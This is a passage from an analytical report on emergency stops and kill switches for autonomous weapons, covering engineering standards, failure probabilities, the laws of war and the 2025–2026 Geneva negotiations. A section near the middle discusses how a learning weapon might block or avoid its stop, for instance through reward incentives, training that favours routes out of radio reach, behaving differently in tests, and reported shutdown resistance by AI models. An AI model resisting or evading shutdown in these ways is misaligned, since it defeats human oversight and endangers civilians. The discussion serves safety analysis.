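This dependence lets the United States degrade a fleet over time, but it does not prove that anyone can halt a jet in flight, and it would be useless as an emergency stop. Even the Swiss statement acknowledges that Switzerland would be fully independent only if it developed its weapons entirely at home. In February 2026 a Dutch state secretary, Gijs Tuinman, said that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*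 notes that his remark does not suggest anyone has tried. An owner who replaced the software would still need spare parts.

Many European governments have kept buying the F-35. According to Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* (2026), Denmark decided to expand its planned fleet from 27 to 43 despite its dispute with Washington over Greenland. Switzerland will probably buy fewer than it planned because of the price. These decisions suggest that buyers can tolerate the dependence or see no good alternative, but they are not evidence of whether the jet has a hidden switch.

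### When the supplier runs the link

A supplier that runs a weapon's communications can act much faster than one that withholds parts. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces began losing contact with drones that flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The drones relied on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Hindustan Times' *Ukraine’s military Starlink is working again, Kyiv says* reports that interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to bring down the Russian jet-powered attack drones bombarding Kyiv and other cities. Ten days later, Ukraine recorded stable connections at over 400 kilometres an hour.

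It is still unclear who made the decision. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and the US government each said only the other could have made it, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Starlink and Starshield operating at 400 kph after week of throttling*. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk authorised the limits himself. Both reports could be true if the White House gave the order and Musk approved it.

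The restoration may not have lasted. Boserup (2026) writes in a personal blog post, *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?*, that President Zelensky reported a limit of 161 kilometres an hour on 12 November. Boserup adds that public evidence does not show how much damage the restrictions caused.

Nobody switched off the drones themselves, and slower ones could still fly. But if an autonomous weapon lands or destroys itself whenever it loses its link, the company that runs the network has some control over that stop, whether or not the company wants that control. A buyer therefore needs to know who controls the link as well as who can send the stop command.

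### Should stop devices be compulsory?

The military objections to compulsory stop devices begin with the risk of false stops, the risk of enemy interference, and the added weight. A uniform rule would also impose the same requirement on the munition near the town and the ship's gun, although their thresholds differ by a factor of nine.

Karl Chang, the US official in the FUNAG volume, argues more broadly against traditional arms control for autonomous weapons. He says that the technology's future is uncertain and that reviews allow states to judge weapons case by case. He also argues that autonomous defences can spare civilians. If a gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, the troops it protects have time to consider their response instead of firing back at once. Chang does not discuss stop devices, but his argument can be extended to them. If a device often shut that gun down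 by mistake, the troops would be under more pressure to return fire hastily, which could kill civilians.

One reply is that a rule can require a result and let the designer choose the means. The designer of a munition could meet such a rule with a timer, which weighs little and has no receiver for the enemy to attack. States have already agreed to require automatic devices on some mines.

Another reply is that the armed forces suffer most of L, while civilians may suffer most of H. Suppose that civilians suffer 8 of the 9 units of harm in the munition example. A commander who counted only military losses would use an H of 1 and stop the munition only once the probability reached 0.5 instead of 0.1. Chang's case-by-case reviews would correct this only if the reviewers gave full weight to civilian losses, and the state that wants the weapon carries out the reviews.

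States that import weapons also worry that a compulsory device could give the supplier more power over them. They could reasonably insist on controlling the stop codes themselves and on having independent experts inspect the device.

The military objections to requiring a radio stop command on every weapon are strong, but they are much weaker against requiring a time limit on munitions that fly beyond their operators' reach. However, a time limit cannot prevent a mistaken attack that happens before the limit expires. The rule that armed forces could most easily accept would therefore leave out what many critics of autonomous weapons most want, which is a person's power to call off an attack.

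## Why is a kill switch not enough by itself?

A kill switch helps only once a weapon is live, and only if a person or a sensor detects the problem in time. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew thought the attack was correct. Engineers therefore treat an emergency stop as a backup to safeguards that prevent faults or limit the damage. Several safeguards protect people much better than one, provided that no single event can disable them all. A more speculative concern is that a weapon that learns might resist being stopped.

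### Emergency stops in engineering standards

*Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, also known as ISO 13850, classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safety functions. In an earlier edition, ISO (1996) called it a backup for when something else fails. A lathe's guard keeps sleeves out of the spindle, but the emergency stop helps only after a sleeve has caught, and only if somebody can reach it.

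ISO also requires that people be able to press the stop without first having to consider the consequences. A lathe can meet this requirement because it is harmless once it stops. The operator of a drone above a market has to consider the consequences because the drone could fall on someone. A stop on a weapon is therefore often a weaker safeguard than the stop on a lathe, and even a lathe must have other safeguards.

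The main standard for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. It lists five ways to deal with a hazard, from most to least effective. The examples here apply them to a loitering munition that hunts military lorries near a town.

| Order | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Use a weapon that can't select targets by itself |
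| 2 | Change the design to make an accident rarer or less severe | Fit a smaller warhead |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Fit a stop that acts at the edge of the permitted area |
| 4 | Add warning devices | Sound an alarm when the munition selects a target |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Practise calling off an attack |

An automatic stop belongs third on the list of safety measures. A stop that an operator must trigger is also a device, but it works only if a warning reaches the operator and training has prepared them to respond, and both of those measures are at the bottom of the list. The Department advises against relying only on the fifth measure, which includes training, when an accident could kill or cause serious injury.

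The standard's risk table combines an accident's severity and probability to rate its risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low. If a fatal accident is likely to happen at some time in a weapon's life, the risk is High. A stop that makes the accident unlikely but still possible lowers the risk to Serious. Even if the probability falls below about one in a million, the risk is still Medium unless the hazard itself is eliminated.

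However, programmes can depart from the order of measures. The Department of Defense asks them to reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a manager can argue that a safer design is too expensive and fit a device instead.

In September 2023 the Department amended the standard to cover harm to civilians. Hales (2023) quotes the plan behind the amendment in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. Under that plan, safety reviews of future weapons were to consider features such as an abort after launch, a way to render the weapon safe, and an adjustable explosive yield. A lower yield would reduce the harm even if the abort failed. None of the changes Hales lists affects the order of measures, and under a U.S. Air Force safety rule, engineers are to apply the order in the amended standard.

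### Failures that a switch cannot prevent

A legal review, which a state carries out before it adopts a weapon, can keep an unlawful design out of service. A munition designed to attack anyone carrying a long metal object could attack a farmer with a hoe. No fault alarm would sound, because the munition would be working as designed. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a person's legal protection can change quickly with their behaviour, and that technical features such as shape or heat can't capture this on their own. A reviewer can reject the whole design, whereas an operator with a switch would have to catch every unlawful attack.

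Testing can find faults before anyone is in danger and show whether the kill switch works. But the results may not stay valid for a weapon that learned to recognise targets from examples. Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that such software becomes less accurate when the world no longer resembles its training data, for instance after an army changes its uniforms. It is also hard to do enough testing. UNIDIR reported that Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres on real roads by 2016 and still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that use machine learning to choose targets.

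Limits on targets prevent mistakes that a supervisor might not recognise. Narrower target criteria might have saved the Tornado, for example. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, though such a list protects only the places planners have mapped. They consider target descriptions riskiest when they also fit civilian objects, such as certain vehicles, unless planners can reliably keep those objects out of the area.

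Limits on a munition's search area and duration give it fewer chances to attack the wrong target. Suppose a civilian lorry drives through the search area every ten minutes, and the munition mistakes one in 50 for a military lorry. The chance of a wrong attack is about 11 per cent in an hour, when the munition encounters six civilian lorries, and 2 per cent in ten minutes, when it encounters one. To reduce the risk as much over the full hour, an operator's stop would have to prevent more than four in five wrong attacks. However, the munition may not find a real target in ten minutes.

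Limiting the number of engagements, or the number of rounds in each, reduces the harm when a mistake happens. The gun in the earlier example fired 40 rounds before its operator could stop it. If it had needed permission to continue after 15 rounds, it would have stopped at 15 even if the operator had fallen asleep. But 15 rounds might be too few to stop a real missile.

An operator with a working switch may still not know when to use it, which a readable interface can help with. Boulanin and colleagues report recommendations that displays should show how accurate their information is likely to be, perhaps by colour. If the screen marks a target as a doubtful match, the operator has a reason to look again. Operators also need training. Hawley, the Patriot engineer, calls an operator without proper training "a warm body at the system's control station". Training has to cover when to trust the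 machine and what to do when it behaves unexpectedly.

Someone also has to monitor things the weapon can't sense. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that different people watch the targets, the surroundings and the weapon's condition. The person watching the surroundings may learn that a school has just closed for the day and children will soon be on the road, even though the weapon and its target look normal.

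The chain of command can supply information that nobody at the weapon has, such as the routes of friendly aircraft. It can also divide a decision between several people, so that one person's error doesn't start an attack. This works only if each person checks the decision, because an officer who always approves what the operator proposes adds a delay but very little safety.

Incident reporting can help prevent the next accident. If an operator stops one munition as it dives at a bus, hundreds of others with the same software may still make the same mistake. The Department of Defense requires a record of known hazards, and a new decision to accept the risk if accidents or users' experience show that it is higher than expected. But reports help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the test results that foreshadowed the Tornado shootdown.

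The switch is still necessary because an ambulance may drive into the area after the lawyers, testers and planners have finished their work. Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the time of the attack.

### Why safeguards need to be independent

Suppose a munition has two stops, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both stops fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each stop's failures are common-cause failures, meaning that a single cause disables both stops. These occur in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands, and the remaining failures coincide by chance in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Both stops then fail about once in 900 demands, more than ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

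both fail = shared share × p + ((1 − shared share) × p)²

In this formula, p is the chance that one stop fails, and the shared share is the proportion of those failures that also disable the other stop.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both stops fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 1 per cent | 5,000 demands |
| 10 per cent | 900 demands |
| 50 per cent | 200 demands |

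Adding a third stop with the same weakness barely helps, because if the common cause disables all three, they still fail together about once in 1,000 demands. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10 per cent to 1 per cent helps far more, without any extra stop. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and a designer would need evidence from the actual weapon to estimate the figure.

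A shared power supply is the easiest common cause of failure to find. If a radio receiver and an electronic timer run on the same battery, a flat battery disables both. A separate battery for the timer solves this, as does a device that stops the weapon when the device itself loses power.

A shared data link is a more serious problem because if it fails, the video, the alarm and the stop command may all fail too. A backup transmitter on the same frequency would do little against jamming, but an onboard timer would still work.

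Two safeguards can also depend on the same information. An area limit and a no-strike list both fail if the munition's position data is wrong. A time limit is a better addition to either of them because it does not depend on position.

A mistaken picture of the situation is the hardest common cause of failure to detect. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile before the F/A-18 shootdown used the same type of radar and may have suffered from the same interference, so the second report only weakly confirmed the first. A second officer's approval of the launch would have added little if that officer was looking at the same false track. A useful check would have come from a different source, such as the returning aircraft's flight plan.

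The formula describes accidental failures. Several safeguards are more likely to fail together when an enemy is looking for a weakness they share, so a low rate of common-cause failures in peacetime tests is only limited reassurance.

The pressure of war can weaken several human safeguards at once. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a personal paper by a US Army colonel, cites the example of submarine warfare. Between the world wars, the United States supported rules against sinking merchant ships without warning, but it abandoned them in its war against Japan. Bell expects states to face similar pressure to use autonomous weapons with fewer restrictions against a strong opponent. A commander who is losing may cut testing and training short and widen the list of targets in the same week, although separate offices are responsible for each. A limit built into the hardware has the advantage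 of being harder to relax, but commanders will object that they may one day have a good reason to do so.

### Can a well-run organisation prevent accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies, however careful their operators are. These technologies have many parts that can affect each other in unexpected ways. They are also "tightly coupled", so a problem in one part passes directly to the next, with no slack. A kill switch needs some slack to be useful, because somebody has to use it between the first failure and the accident.

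In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow's best-known case, the operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit their idea of how the plant worked. A weapon's supervisor could dismiss a correct warning for the same reason and not use the kill switch.

UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled. It cites "Flash War", a talk by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. The title refers to "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs react to each other so quickly that prices collapse before people can intervene. Weapons on opposing sides might react to each other in a similar way. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everybody, but neither army can switch off the other's weapons, so a commander who switches off their own may leave their troops undefended.

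Supporters of high reliability theory are more optimistic. They argue that an organisation can run dangerous technology very safely if it puts safety first, trains constantly, duplicates important parts, learns from mistakes and lets people on the spot respond to surprises. UNIDIR accepts that aircraft carrier crews, nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres have fewer accidents than one might expect.

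Autonomous weapons may lack the conditions behind these successes. Air traffic controllers handle flights all day, see most problems as they develop, and share an interest in safety with the pilots. A weapon may face its first real test in combat, out of its operator's sight, against an enemy trying to make it fail. UNIDIR adds that safety always competes with other aims. A commander planning a surprise attack may want radio silence, which would prevent the operator from monitoring the weapon or shutting it down.

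The two theories also disagree about backups. In high reliability theory, duplication makes a system safer than its individual parts. Perrow's followers reply that each extra safeguard is another part that can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest. Hawley's account of how the Patriot's standby setting interacted with automatic mode supports this view. Still, batteries without the setting could have fired even sooner, so the case is a reason to design the safeguard better.

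Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Suppose a stop prevents nine out of ten wrong attacks. If commanders trust it so much that they accept missions with ten times the risk of a wrong attack, civilians are no safer. UNIDIR bases this concern on the theory that people adjust their behaviour to the risk they perceive, and on accidents in aviation and medicine where people relied too much on automation, but it has no figures for weapons.

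Perrow's theory is hard to test because he calls accidents inevitable without specifying how often they will happen. One accident in 50 years and one a month would both fit the theory. The high reliability view is also hard to test, because its supporters can blame any accident on the organisation's failure to follow their advice.

The theory is more useful as a guide to design. Complexity and tight coupling are matters of degree, and engineers can reduce both, which would help a careful crew as much as a careless one. A munition that waits ten seconds between choosing a target and diving is less tightly coupled than one that dives at once. A timer with a few parts and its own battery adds much less complexity than a second computer connected to the first. Limiting a weapon to one engagement keeps an error from spreading to the next target.

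### Would a learning weapon resist a stop?

The failures described so far are all accidents, mistakes or the work of an enemy. Some AI researchers raise the possibility that a system might itself interfere with the kill switch, because being stopped would prevent it from completing its task.

An autonomous weapon could have an incentive to block its kill switch even without any fear of being switched off. Suppose it gets ten points for completing a mission and none if an operator stops it first, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance of being stopped. Its expected score is eight points if it leaves the switch alone and ten if it blocks it. A system that maximises its expected score will therefore block the switch unless doing so carries a penalty of more than two points.

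Changing the scores is an obvious remedy but difficult to get right. If a stop is also worth ten points, the system gains nothing by blocking it, but it also has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working and might let it fail while pursuing something else. If a stop is worth twelve points, the system does best by provoking one.

Colijn and Podar apply this argument to autonomous weapons, citing *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. In their invented example, a weapon has orders to "defend at all costs". The situation calms down and commanders recall the weapon, but it treats the recall as contrary to its orders and carries on. Colijn and Podar criticise the draft text of the Geneva talks for neglecting this possibility.

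No test or example from a weapon in service supports the case, so it shows how resistance might happen but not how likely it is. The case also depends heavily on the invented order. An engineer could avoid that particular conflict by giving a recall priority over every other order, although this would not settle how a system that learned its own strategy would behave.

The usual reply to the concern that a weapon might resist being stopped is that most weapons in service don't reason about whether someone will stop them. To resist deliberately, a weapon would have to predict the stop, plan ahead and have some way to interfere. The Phalanx has no plan that a stop could disrupt, and a switch that disconnects its firing circuit would work even if it did. Bell's analysis is consistent with this reply because it covers only "narrow" AI that performs specific military tasks. But he doesn't discuss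 resistance to being stopped, and his focus on narrow AI doesn't guarantee that future weapons will stay narrow.

A system can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about stops or having a goal of escaping control. Suppose developers train a drone in simulation by rewarding successful missions, and some of the simulated operators stop it. Flights behind hills might score better because the stop command doesn't reach the drone there, so training would favour those routes. Developers could check for this by changing how often stops occur in the simulation and seeing whether the drone's routes change.

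In experiments, some advanced AI models have resisted attempts to shut them down. These results make the objection more credible for future weapons that use similar models to plan, but they have little relevance to a radar-guided gun.

Colijn and Podar also warn that an AI system may behave well in tests and differently in use. Testing and the kill switch could then fail together, because the same software would pass the test and later resist the stop. The best protection is a separate hardware stop that the learning software can't alter. The drone could still avoid the stop command by flying out of radio range, unless its receiver stops it when the signal disappears. Such a receiver would cause more false stops when an enemy jams the link.

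## What do international law and military rules require?

No treaty in force requires autonomous weapons in general to have a stop device, although rules exist for torpedoes and certain mines. Hague Convention VIII (1907) forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless once they have missed their target. The laws of war require people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which they can't do if the weapon can't receive an order. States meeting in Geneva have discussed requiring stop devices, but a timer alone would satisfy their December 2025 draft. US and NATO policies call for a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but governments can change these policies without anyone else's consent.

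### The duty to call off an attack

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Even after these precautions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

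Suppose a commander launches a munition to search for military lorries for three hours. After 40 minutes, a patrol reports that refugees are driving into the area. If the munition could mistake their vehicles for military ones, the commander has to call off the attack. This duty still applies if there is no working link to the munition, but nobody can then carry it out.

This does not make every weapon without a recall function illegal. Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and Article 57 does not forbid them. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place the gunners have chosen, so little can change in the meantime. If refugees enter the area at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that some arrive while a weapon is searching is about 3 per cent for a 20-minute search and 26 per cent for a three-hour one.

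The ICRC concludes that commanders must make many of their legal judgments before they activate an autonomous weapon, because they don't choose its exact target or the moment it strikes. They must ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. On this view, launching a munition that nobody could recall would probably be unlawful if refugees were already on nearby roads. The launch may have been lawful if their arrival was a complete surprise, even if the munition killed them.

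A reliable recall function can therefore make more missions lawful, because the commander can respond to some changes instead of having to rule them all out beforehand. This gives armed forces their own reason to fit one. However, the duty to cancel begins when the problem "becomes apparent", which may never happen if nobody is watching. Commanders can't avoid the duty by choosing not to watch, since Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, but it does not specify how closely they must monitor a weapon after launch.

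A timer can't perform this duty. It ends the attack at a set moment, whatever anyone has learned in the meantime.

The United States, India and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which applies to states regardless of the treaties they have signed. According to the Red Cross's study of that law, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. A state could argue that nothing was feasible once a weapon without a receiver was in the air. It would then be better to ask whether the state was right to choose that weapon.

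### What the Geneva draft asked for

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control (Section III, paragraph 7). Under item D, they should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Because item D uses "and/or", a loitering munition with a self-destruct timer would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the munition from diving at a bus in its first minute. The draft also does not limit how long the timer can run, so a munition that destroyed itself after a month would comply. Unlike the mine rule, the draft sets no maximum failure rate.

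The draft also doesn't define "timely," which could mean before the weapon does any harm, before it attacks another target, or as fast as the equipment allows. The gun in the earlier example, which fired 40 rounds at the wrong target before its operator could stop it, would fail the first test but might pass the other two.

The loose wording is practical because a strict requirement that people be able to stop a weapon by command would exclude weapons that work under water or in heavy jamming. But a more precise text could still allow them. The ICRC proposes "timely intervention and deactivation, or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". The words "where necessary" make devices that act without a command a fallback, so a manufacturer would have to explain why people couldn't stop the weapon themselves. The ICRC does not define "timely" either.

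Item B of the same paragraph asks states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It may offer more protection than item D when no one can reach the munition.

### The argument over deactivation

The UN group of governmental experts held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, shows that states were far apart on deactivation.

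India's delegate said it may not always be possible to deactivate or neutralise a weapon in time, because this depends on its design. That is true of many existing munitions, but it is a weak argument against a rule meant to influence design. India also wanted wording to cover other ways of aborting an attack, such as redirecting the weapon to another target. Redirection might help if the original target had become unlawful, but it would be dangerous if the weapon's target recognition were faulty.

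The United States doubted that deactivation would always be necessary to comply with the rules on attacks, and preferred a longer list of measures from which states could choose. A missile that searches for warships for two minutes over an otherwise empty stretch of sea may indeed be lawful even if no one can deactivate it, but this only shows that a rule would need exceptions. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, people already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, so a deactivation requirement would change little for most weapons now in use.

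South Korea, France and Czechia also treated the measures as options that a particular weapon might not need. Italy and Spain wanted to keep the line on deactivation, and Cuba wanted to strengthen it by putting the "effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation" into the main paragraph on control.

Ireland's proposal could have had the greatest effect on stop devices, although it did not mention them. It would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate said that this would not require constant direct control, but that a single decision before activation could no longer replace human judgement indefinitely. A long-range munition probably could not meet that standard without a commanded stop or some similar way to intervene.

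Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system", because it might imply constant oversight. Without the phrase, a commander could claim that setting a timer before launch gave effect to their judgement.

A dispute about word order raised the same problem. The chair had changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", partly to satisfy the United States, which pointed out that weapons have contained automated controls for decades. Egypt objected that technical controls alone might then make a weapon compliant. If control can be automated, a timer counts as control. Under Egypt's approach, a timer would be acceptable only as a way of carrying out a person's judgement about the particular attack.

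The chair also deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could measure and verify. Czechia supported the deletion because a defensive system facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times within seconds. Both arguments are reasonable, and a rule could have kept the limit for munitions that search for targets while exempting missile defences.

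### What the final report changed

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for that day, he had removed a paragraph that some states wanted to keep. Austria said the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The group then adopted its report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed.

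The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In its statement on the night of adoption, Türkiye referred to 36D as a provision on mission parameters, so the measures on control appear to be in paragraph 36 of the report. In earlier drafts, the line on deactivation came right after that provision.

It is uncertain whether the final text kept the line on deactivation. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to keep it. The organisation later listed what the final text had lost, and deactivation was not on the list. This suggests that some version survived, but neither the chair's later presentation of the report nor Türkiye's statement mentions the line. Anyone who wants to rely on it should check paragraph 36, especially for the words "and/or"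 and "timely".

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final version removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and reliability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria also regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript of a preparatory meeting in September.

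The December draft said that states "must" take its measures into account in design, development and use. The loss of "design and development" matters because a commander can shorten a mission on the day but can't add a separate receiver, a timer with its own battery or a fuze that can return to safe. Engineers have to design those in years earlier. If the measures apply only to use, a state can buy 10,000 munitions that have no emergency stop. Its commanders then have to leave them in storage whenever a mission requires a stop, which a commander who is losing a battle may not do.

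Legal reviews could fill part of this gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons while they are studying, developing or acquiring them, so a reviewer can ask how people would stop a weapon before it enters service. But the reviewer applies existing law, which does not require a stop device on most weapons. A reviewer might approve a munition without one on condition that commanders use it only for short missions in empty areas.

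### Türkiye's reading

Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye interprets "must" in the text as referring only to the duties a state already has, which are fewer for states outside Additional Protocol I. It also holds that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase.

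Under this reading, a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Three days earlier, Türkiye had argued that weapons need such autonomy to complete their missions when an enemy disrupts communications. A drone that lost its link could therefore acceptably continue its attack within those parameters, even though nobody could stop it.

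Türkiye added that the report does not require states to share source code. Many other states would probably insist on the same protection. If states withhold their code, outsiders will find it harder to verify a stop that depends on the weapon's software than a separate hardware switch, which they could test without the code.

The statement does not bind other countries. It does show that states could join the consensus without agreeing on what the text requires.

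### The two-year mandate

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met from 16 to 20 November 2026. A News reports that the conference gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The result could therefore be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

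Even if the group agrees on a protocol in 2028, the protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Under the Convention, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it.

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but decisions require consensus, so a single opponent can block them. Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. Voting for negotiations is easier than accepting binding limits on one's own weapons, so the larger number may overstate support for a strict treaty.

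The ICRC regretted that the conference did not immediately agree to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. A requirement for stop devices would belong to the restrictions, because the ICRC does not think such a device would make either of the first two types acceptable.

Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to decide how to exercise that control. A state could then decide that its weapons need no stop at all. The United States said that control and human judgement help to implement existing rules but are not legal standards in themselves. Both positions are compatible with voluntary guidance on stop devices. A binding requirement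 is unlikely to be adopted while the two countries hold these positions, because the process needs their consent.

### National and allied rules

US military policy requires more than US diplomats would accept as law. The main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

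This policy applies to design and covers both automatic and commanded stops. It does not say how quickly a stop must work, or require that people be able to recall a weapon that ends its engagements by itself. The department can also revise the directive or grant exceptions without asking any other country, so a manufacturer should check whether the 2023 version has been replaced.

NATO adopted a principle of "governability" in its 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence. Allies should be able to detect unintended consequences and take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle covers all AI, from logistics software to weapons, and sets no time limit or failure rate. It may not cover some older autonomous weapons. An ally could argue that a radar-guided gun that follows fixed rules contains no AI, even though it can do as much damage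 as one that runs on machine learning.

Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". However, it accepts that real-time supervision may sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles. A British weapon could therefore comply if people set its limits beforehand, even if no one could interrupt a particular attack.

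In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China listed the inability to terminate a weapon once started as one of five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons. The others are that they are lethal, operate without any human control, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, almost no weapon would qualify. A lethal munition that nobody could stop would not count as unacceptable as long as it did not learn by itself, and few armed forces would want a weapon that met the whole description.

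The same paper sets a much stricter standard for acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A loitering munition with only a self-destruct timer would fall between the two categories. The timer means it is not impossible to terminate, but nobody can suspend it before the timer runs out. If China applied the stricter standard to its own forces, every autonomous weapon would need a commanded stop and a link that worked until the last moment of the attack.

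## How should a device be chosen and tested?

A buyer should first identify what the weapon might do wrong, then settle how fast and how reliably the device must act, and only then choose one. Engineers can demonstrate the reliability of a simple switch in a day or two of repeated tests, but they can't do the same for a supervisor's alertness or for a munition that every test destroys. Even thousands of perfect trials reveal little about how a device will perform with new software, against a determined enemy or in a situation that nobody imagined. If no device meets the requirements, the buyer should restrict the weapon to missions that don't require one, or not buy it.

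### The steps in order

No published standard covers every part of choosing a stop for an autonomous weapon. The procedure below uses standards for machines, industrial plants and missile ranges where they exist. The rest combines accident reports, human-factors research and stopping calculations.

| Step | What the buyer settles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which dangerous behaviours the device has to end | Established methods of hazard analysis |
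| 2 | The safe state in each phase of use | Established for machines, synthesis for weapons |
| 3 | The longest acceptable stopping time | Range rules for the equipment, synthesis for the people |
| 4 | How often the device may fail on demand | IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment |
| 5 | How often it may stop a healthy weapon | Synthesis |
| 6 | Whether it is independent of the weapon's software | Range rules |
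| 7 | What it does without a link | Range rules, adapted for jamming |
| 8 | Whether an enemy or supplier could trigger or block it | Synthesis |
| 9 | Whether to restrict or reject the weapon if no device qualifies | Synthesis, in line with the US order of safety measures |

The order of the questions matters because each answer narrows the choice. A buyer who starts with a catalogue might choose a radio stop for its high reliability rating, even though the gun does its damage before anyone can press the button. Working out first how quickly the gun must be stopped would rule out that device.

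### Listing the dangerous behaviours

A fault tree starts with one accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Suppose a munition has selected a bus. The stop fails if the operator doesn't notice in time (1 chance in 10), the receiver is broken (1 in 100) or its battery is flat (1 in 200). If these events are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 11 per cent. A perfect receiver would reduce it only to about 10 per cent, so money is better spent on the display.

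The method needs a probability for every event. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that software and people don't fail at random as worn parts do. American practice partly reflects this objection. Conference slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote a military handbook under which analysts must set the probability of a software error at 1 unless they have evidence for a lower figure. An analyst who did this for the munition's target recognition would assume that it will select the bus, and would have to rely entirely on the other safeguards to protect it. The assumption is severe, but it keeps a supplier from using an optimistic accuracy figure to excuse a weak stop.

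Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, to look for commands that become dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the way, so the software selected a missile in a better position, which was live. No part had failed, so a fault tree built from component failures would not have included this hazard.

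An analyst using STPA asks how each command could cause harm in four ways. Here they are for the command that stops a loitering munition:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The munition dives at a bus and the operator is watching another screen |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The command cuts the motor above a market |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The motor stops before the munition has turned away from the town |
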